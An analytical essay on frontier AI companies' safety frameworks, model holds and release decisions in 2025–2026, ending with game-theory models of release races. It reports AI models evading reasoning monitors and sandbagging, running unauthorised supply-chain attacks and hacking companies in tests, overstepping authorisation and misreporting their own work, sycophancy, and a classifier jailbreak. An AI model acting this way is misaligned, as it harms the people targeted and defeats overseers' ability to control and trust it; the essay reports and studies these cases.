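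Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the old pledge, the company now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models.

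In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) argued that test results were often inconclusive when a model was near a threshold. Two weeks earlier, for example, it had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic also argued that no company alone could meet the most demanding requirements, such as protecting model weights against the most capable governments. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued.

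Chris Painter, METR's policy director, replied in the same *Time* article that a threshold can work as a tripwire. Without one, he feared, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's first argument is not a full answer to this concern, because if tests can't show whether a model has crossed a line, the company can act as though it has, which is the purpose of the words "cannot rule out". The second argument is stronger, because a promise that a company expects to break gives the public false comfort.

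In April, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, which is true of any company and commits it to nothing. Anthropic nevertheless restricted Mythos Preview that month and held back new frontier models in November, though it was not obliged to do either. The rewrite didn't end withholding at Anthropic, but it made it harder to show that the company should have withheld a model and failed to.

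Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fourth revision in four and a half months. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, can request external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anyone checking whether Anthropic followed the policy for a particular model therefore has to use the version that applied on the day of the decision.

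### OpenAI narrows its list and makes an exception for rivals

Under its first framework, of December 2023, OpenAI graded a model after its safeguards were in place and could release it only if the grade was "medium" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI assesses how capable the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough for that capability. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new structure was more sensible. He also welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it mostly didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

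Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the new version also dropped mass manipulation from the list of tracked dangers. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that many problems of persuasion call for a response from society, but argued that OpenAI was still responsible. He pointed out that under the first version, a model reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model would be dangerous whether or not it met the five criteria.

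Manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. That document has entries for "harmful manipulation" and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach, does not include manipulation in its list of dangers.

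The April 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and make sure the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

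That last condition is meant to keep companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards to match each other's. Without it, either of two companies could start a decline that neither wanted. But the condition works only if OpenAI can compare its safeguards with a competitor's, and competitors rarely publish enough detail for that. OpenAI would also be making the comparison when it most wanted to release a model.

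Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made their commitments depend partly on what other developers do. Anthropic said in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, since its own models would then add little risk. In that case it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.4 of the policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

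On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework and would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* noted that much of the framework dated back to 2023. The agents responsible for the attack on Hugging Face were still being tested, which showed how poorly a framework built around release could address such risks.

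OpenAI had not publicly replaced the framework by early November. Its safety newsroom listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November, and on 5 November the company still used the old "Critical" label for a new model. It has changed its practices more than its published rules, and now requires alignment tests before internal use, closer monitoring of models that use tools, and stronger isolation for training. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not resume work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. This rule for internal work is stricter than a two-week pause because it keeps work stopped until the faults are fixed.

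### Low marks from outside

Independent researchers have found that most of what the frameworks should contain is missing or vague. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

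The most common gaps directly affect release decisions. Companies generally failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, to specify the capabilities that would make them pause development, or to search systematically for risks not yet identified. The first two omissions leave a company free to decide case by case. Because of the third, even a company that follows its framework perfectly may miss a serious risk that the framework doesn't cover.

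The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked a panel of independent experts to grade AI companies for its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. The index used 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

Neither exercise measures how safe a company's models are. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company could raise its score by writing a better policy, even if it then ignored it. The Index also considers conduct, but its overall grade depends on much besides frameworks. Both exercises predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. The scores are still useful for comparing what companies have put in writing, and they show that even the highest-scoring companies have left most of the important decisions open.

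### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if a model reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but GPT-6 Astra reached it before the company had done so.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it estimated added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the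 monitored work. By 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

OpenAI therefore halted some of Astra's development and let the rest continue under rules it was still writing. The 2025 text can be read strictly, as requiring all development to stop until the new standard was complete, or as allowing work to continue under the new controls because that work already met the standard. Only OpenAI had the authority to choose between these readings.

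On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

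This evidence shows great skill, but one browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, found large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges, but Astra solved none in the top "Elite" category. OpenAI could have used these gaps to argue for the lower rating. It chose the higher one despite the added time and expense, which is good evidence that the company took the threshold seriously.

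Next OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were good enough, both against criminals using Astra and against Astra acting on its own. On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, and more than a 99 percent chance with Sol. OpenAI therefore also added classifiers, treated suspicious accounts more strictly, and reserved the most advanced cyber work for a small group of testers.

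OpenAI recreated conditions from the Hugging Face attack to see whether Astra would misbehave without a criminal's help. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks that they could shortcut by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, two days after the rating. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme came first, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing a sample attack to prove a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*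 (2026) noted that this also stops some legitimate work by people defending their systems. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it planned to widen defenders' access later.

The release documents also disclosed a serious weakness. As a second layer of defence, OpenAI was relying on monitors that read the reasoning Astra writes out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

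OpenAI replied in its *Safety overview* (2026) that these failures came mainly from tests in which researchers had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The argument is reasonable if the evidence of good behaviour is sound, but if Astra behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, both layers would be weaker than they looked. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

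A less favourable result followed on 28 September, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such attacks, an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra completed an attack of this kind on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol, although nobody had asked either model to do so.

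The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figure doesn't show how often customers' copies would do this. Astra is also better at hacking than Sol, and may have completed attacks that Sol would have tried but failed to complete. But the finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's broad claim that Astra was far more likely to stay within its authorised scope. The two organisations used different scenarios, and a model can stay within scope in one scenario but not in another. OpenAI's zero in its own test was therefore weaker support for the release than it appeared.

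### Did the framework decide anything?

Once OpenAI couldn't rule out the framework's Critical level, staff had to stop work that fell short of the new controls, and the company extended its monitoring the same day. According to the system card, the framework required safeguards even for internal deployment. Without a written threshold, managers could have debated for weeks whether the early results were alarming enough to act on.

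Even so, the threshold was only one reason for OpenAI's caution. The company had already paused some training and tightened its controls because of the Hugging Face attack, which involved other models. It's impossible to tell how much of the August work OpenAI would have done because of the attack alone.

The framework had much less influence over the final decision. OpenAI had not published a minimum refusal rate for releasing Astra, or an alignment test result that would block the launch. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a company releasing the model with weaker safeguards could have used the same words. Its announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September don't name the person or committee that made the decision. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which credits OpenAI with unusually full disclosure, points out that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold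 and the scale it belongs to, and also does the assessing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from mid-November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, but they arrived too late for this decision.

So the framework largely determined when OpenAI would slow down, but its leaders chose when to end the slowdown. The framework also affected which customers got access to which models. In November OpenAI gave a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers and planned to expand access within weeks to everyone approved for its most advanced security programme, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI now treats the rating as a reason to choose customers carefully, whereas it previously expected to rewrite its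 rules before reaching that level.

Capability thresholds also miss some reasons to withhold a model, because they measure only what the model can do. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later in September because of concerns about how it behaved.

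## What companies did when they found a deficiency

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. During internal testing, its researchers found that the model went beyond its instructions and misreported its own work, and on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not go ahead with the launch. Few companies have stated so clearly which fault led them to withhold a finished model.

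### Was GPT-6.1 Astra delayed or cancelled?

According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model OpenAI held back "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, which summarises Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model sometimes used outside tools and services when doing so could be risky. Jain's published remarks don't include failure rates or a definition of the bar, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model fell.

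The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which may have contributed to the trouble. OpenAI calls giving up in this way "laziness", and Jain described a trade-off between avoiding it and staying within scope. Suppose a user asks a model to update a sales report, but the file is locked. A lazy model stops and reports the problem, while a persistent one might use a password it finds in a colleague's folder. Training the model to finish more tasks can make it more likely to use the password, but if OpenAI penalizes overstepping too heavily, the model may start giving up again. This fault is harder to fix than a missing warning because engineers have to change how the model behaves across many kinds of task.

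Reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, wrote for the Associated Press that the company was delaying the release. Digital Trends called it a cancellation, and Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, relaying Reuters, reported that OpenAI had confirmed abandoning the launch and had given no new date. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the earlier version as scrapped. The cancellation meant a delay for customers, who got an improved Astra 50 days after the announcement and between 17 and 47 days later than planned, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind.

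OpenAI hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base model, the network that pretraining produces, in later GPT-6 models, according to Digital Trends. The hold did not stop OpenAI from releasing other models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI upgraded its cheaper Sol model to version 6.1 at its developer conference, the day after it confirmed the Astra decision. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers on the same day, priced 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra.

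Customers can test GPT-6.2 Astra for the two faults, but they can't compare it with the unreleased version. OpenAI would have to publish both versions' scores on the same tests to show that it had repaired the faults. Its account of the cancellation is still fairly credible, because the company admitted the failure just before a conference where it had previously presented new products.

### Anthropic's November disclosures and Meta's delay

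In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described three delays at different stages of a model's life, but he identified a specific fault only for the hold on general releases. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson quotes him. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a criminal who got past Fable's classifiers would have something close to Mythos.

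In the passage, Amodei doesn't name the held models, say when the hold began or define the standard. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the hold covers some of Anthropic's frontier models. The company had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Either the hold began after that or, as Amodei's wording suggests, it covers only models more capable than those two. In both cases, Anthropic kept selling its newest products while holding back models that the public had never seen.

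Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. The restriction meant the company got less help from the model with its own work. The source doesn't mention a particular fault or how long the restriction lasted.

It also contrasts with Anthropic's treatment of "Model 2", the unreleased model its staff were using heavily in August. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic called Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been over Claude Opus 4.6. A company might keep such a model in-house because it is dangerous or expensive to run, or because customers would barely notice the difference. An unreleased model is therefore not evidence of a safety hold unless the company gives safety as the reason.

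Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January and used the time to strengthen its defences. The delay was not a response to a security incident or a credible concern about one, according to Amodei's statement in Lotz. Mathur reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without severity ratings, it is unclear how many of these were serious. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, as Business Today notes, so Anthropic postponed one large training run without stopping its work on new models.

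Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He cited the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he told AI companies to police themselves without anyone's permission.

According to KTVU, Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, after what Meta called a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. That incident may have contributed to the delay. The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without a collective agreement. But outsiders can't judge whether this kind of self-policing works unless they know which fault Meta found and what it changed before launch.

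### Launches that went ahead

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. On 2 May OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

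OpenAI traced the model's *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement and flattery, largely to a change in training. The company had begun to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had no launch test that measured sycophancy. Its trial with users couldn't make up for that, because people tend to like being flattered, and sycophancy would have raised a score based on how much they liked the update.

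On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began to replace the update with the old version, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had been live for about three days in a product with roughly 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI had satisfied the tests-finished rule, since it ran its planned tests and the model passed, but it had not treated its testers' unease as a fault to investigate. Afterwards it promised to block launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. It also promised an optional trial phase for some updates and better tests for sycophancy. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later fits the promise to block launches, because OpenAI stopped the model over its behaviour even though it had improved in other respects.

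Some companies launched models in 2025 before publishing their test results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published the first model card for it, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that it had already tested the model's safety. But it had opened the model to anyone with a free account soon after launch. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul.

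xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, and published one on 20 August, six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. During those six weeks a customer couldn't tell whether xAI had found nothing wrong, had found faults and launched anyway, or had done too little testing to know. A late document helps researchers, but it can't help people who have already decided to rely on the model.

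A company can also remove a requirement before a model fails to meet it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the fourth level in its safety framework, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without fully keeping that promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the next level. Anthropic had published the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but left it out of its main list of revisions.

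When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer any request its classifiers flagged as risky, and that users would always be told. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic was changing course after criticism for quietly downgrading certain other requests. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* links the hidden limits to machine-learning research. Such limits may be reasonable, but hiding them misleads people who test the model, because they will underestimate what it can do if they don't know its answers were deliberately weakened.

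### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

A much larger problem followed within days, when somebody apparently got past Fable 5's classifiers soon after its release, as Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reports. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95 percent of sessions never triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, but that figure only measures how rarely the classifiers interrupted users.

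The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, an export control directive that cited national security, covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, presumably because it couldn't reliably check the nationality of everyone who used its website or software built on its models.

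The administration said that Fable could return when Anthropic "fixed" the jailbreak. On the seventh day, thezvi argued in *AI #173* that this was impossible because skill at writing secure code can't be cleanly separated from skill at attacking it. Anthropic could stop blocking similar requests, which would leave nothing to get around, or remove much of the model's ability to program, but neither would be a fix in the ordinary sense.

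This is a good objection to demanding a complete repair, but a weaker one to demanding partial improvements. Anthropic could have blocked the known method, watched for variations on it and banned accounts that used them. An attacker would then need more time and skill, even if the model remained just as capable.

Fable 5 was back after about 18 days. A government order had taken it offline, so Anthropic needed the government's consent to restore it, as it did for Mythos 5. It is less clear what Anthropic had to change to get that consent. If a complete fix was impossible, officials must have accepted something less, such as a partial repair, closer monitoring or a judgment that the remaining risk was tolerable. Their stated condition followed the faults-fixed rule, but the outcome looks more like a decision about acceptable risk.

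The suspension also shows that finding a fault after release can disrupt customers' work. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning, whereas nobody had to rebuild anything when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had kept Mythos-class models from the public from February to June while it prepared stronger safeguards, but those safeguards still failed soon after the public got access.

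### Can outsiders check a hold?

The public could see Fable 5 go off sale and return, but it has much less information when a company holds back a model that was never on sale.

| Case | Fault, and who found it | Found before or after launch | What happened | How long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Overstepping and misreporting; OpenAI's researchers | Before | OpenAI cancelled it | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra | The successor's behaviour |
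| Anthropic's held models | Weak misuse classifiers; Anthropic | Before | Anthropic paused general release | No end date | Whether new models go on sale |
| Anthropic's restricted model | No stated fault | Before | Anthropic limited internal use | Not stated | Almost nothing |
| Meta's Muse model | Safety and security concerns; Meta | Before | Meta delayed the launch | Unclear | The launch, but not the reason for its date |
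| GPT-4o update | Sycophancy; testers sensed a problem, users saw it | Both | OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it | About 3 days before withdrawal began | The fault and its removal |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No safety document; outside critics | After | Google published one | About 3 weeks | The document, once published |
| Grok 4 | No safety document; outside critics | After | xAI published one | 6 weeks | The document, once published |
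| Claude Fable 5 | Jailbreak; finder unclear | After | Anthropic disabled it on government orders | About 18 days | The loss and return of access |

Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, objects to the pretraining delay because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts, and because Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The same objection applies to the release hold, since outsiders never saw a launch schedule for the held models. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker went further, accusing Anthropic of missing its schedule and then calling the delay moral restraint.

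Even when a company has clearly withheld a model, its reason can be hard to establish. The Executive Brief lists three explanations people have offered for the Mythos hold: the model was too dangerous, Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve it widely, or the company feared rivals would copy it by training on its answers. Any of these would have kept the model from the public for months, and more than one may be true. A company with several reasons for waiting has an incentive to announce the one that makes it look best.

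The evidence for the pretraining delay is better than the critics' strongest claims suggest. In the prospectus it published on 26 October, before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. Tech Trenches points to this disclosure and accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the safety explanation for its November essay, since it had given investors much the same one a month earlier. But the disclosure concerned the training delay, so it does little to confirm the hold on releases.

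Amodei has also defended Anthropic's record by pointing to what it gave up to be cautious. In October he wrote that holding back Mythos had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. A company that gives up something valuable is more believable than one that only talks about safety, but the size of this sacrifice is Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the November essay, although Tech Trenches cautions that index funds also had to buy the stock that day. If investors reward a company for announcing delays, the announcements are weaker evidence of sacrifice.

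Outside evaluators with an employee's access could answer the critics more directly, because they could read the launch schedule, see the list of open faults and ask staff why a date had changed. Amodei argued for such access in September, conceding that in Anthropic's long safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). His November essay adds that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

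In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes AI companies' commitment to give evaluators access but finds that they have not fully honoured it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions, but readers couldn't check them against the redacted evidence.

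Evaluators who find a fault also can't always confirm that it has been fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For a company that follows the faults-fixed rule, verifying a fix matters at least as much as finding the fault.

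The critics are right that a company's announcement can't prove that it held back a model, but this problem is fairly easy to fix. Before each planned launch, a developer could give its evaluators the launch date, the unresolved faults and the results that would end a delay. If the date moved, the evaluators could publicly confirm the change and that the stated fault was on the list, without revealing technical secrets. With this arrangement, readers would have known in November whether Anthropic's release hold had a start date and a standard for ending it.

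### Holds and overrides that leave no trace

The known cases are not a representative sample of what companies do, because the public learns of a hold only if the company announces it or somebody reveals it. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to Constantin, but did not announce its restriction on Mythos Preview until April.

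Companies can also be slow to reveal faults they find. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies during a test in May. Anthropic found three similar break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Without such a review, a company could honestly report that it knew of no break-ins even if some had occurred.

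A developer gets no credit for caution if it repairs a model and launches three weeks late without telling anyone, and a manager who quietly overrules a worried tester is blamed only if the fault later becomes obvious. Publicly known cases can therefore misrepresent how often companies hold models back. Suppose companies find 100 serious faults, hold the model in 50 cases and launch anyway in the other 50. If they announce 40 of the holds and reporters uncover five of the overrides, 89 percent of the publicly known cases will be holds. If they announce only ten holds and users discover 30 overrides, the figure will be 25 percent, even though companies held the model in half the cases both times.

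The overrides that become public are also likely to involve faults that ordinary users can notice. Millions of people could notice GPT-4o's flattery in ordinary conversation, but hardly anyone would notice that a new model gave slightly better help to a poisoner, because few people ask for such help and those who do have no reason to complain. The known overrides may therefore be less serious than the unknown ones, and a launch that draws no complaints is weak evidence that the company had no serious warning beforehand.

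Ranking companies by their public mistakes is risky because the count depends partly on what each company discloses. Outsiders know that testers doubted the GPT-4o update because OpenAI wrote about it. A company that ignored the same warning and published nothing would appear to have made fewer mistakes.

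## Competitive pressure against delay

A company that holds back a model gives its rivals time to sell theirs. Every developer might prefer another month of testing but still launch early because it expects the others to. Outsiders seldom see managers make this choice, but a simple game-theory model shows what it depends on.

### A release game for two companies

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a model with a fault that would take six weeks to fix. Each must decide whether to wait or release now, without knowing the other's choice. If both wait or both release, they split the market and each earns 5. If only one releases, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. A company that releases early also loses an expected 2 through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers caused by the fault. The numbers are invented.

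| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **A releases** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If company B waits, company A gets 6 by releasing and 5 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and 2 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both release and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both companies are careful and right about the fault.

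The result depends on how much of the harm the releasing company bears. If it expects to bear harm of *c*, releasing gets it 8 − *c* when its rival waits and 5 − *c* when its rival releases, while waiting gets it 5 and 2. Waiting is better in both cases once *c* exceeds 3. If the total expected harm from an early release is 10, a company that bears a fifth of it loses 2 and releases, while one that bears a third loses 3.3 and waits.

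The incentives also depend on how much a company earns by releasing alone. If it earns only 6, it keeps 4 after the harm is deducted, which is less than the 5 it would get if both companies waited. But if its rival releases, it still gets 3 by releasing and only 2 by waiting. Both waiting and both releasing are now stable, because neither company can gain by switching alone. Which one they reach depends on how much each trusts the other to wait. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) and releasing is worth 4p + 3(1 − p), so A should wait if *p* is above one half. A believable promise from B to wait would therefore give A more reason to wait, whereas in the original game it would only make releasing more tempting.

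Real companies also compete again at the next launch. Suppose each company waits until the other releases early, and from then on always releases early itself. In the original game, the first company to release early gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. It does better to keep waiting if it values the next round's earnings at more than a third of today's. This arrangement requires each company to notice when the other cuts its testing short, which is difficult from outside. It also fails if one launch could decide the contest permanently.

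### When the first to finish takes everything

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the winner's safety level matters. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing a higher safety level reduces a team's chance of winning. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

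A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with taking fewer safety precautions.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team chooses

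**s = μ ÷ (n × e)**, up to a maximum of 1.

To see why, suppose a team raises its safety level by a tiny amount *x*. It wins one time in *n*, and making those wins safer is worth x/n. But its chance of winning falls by x/μ, and each win it loses to an equally careful rival leaves it worse off by s × e. The team stops adding safety when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives the formula.

In two other cases, the teams have more information. A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c ÷ (ne − e + 1). If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team takes just enough risk to stay in front, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. The table applies these rules with μ = 1.

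| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

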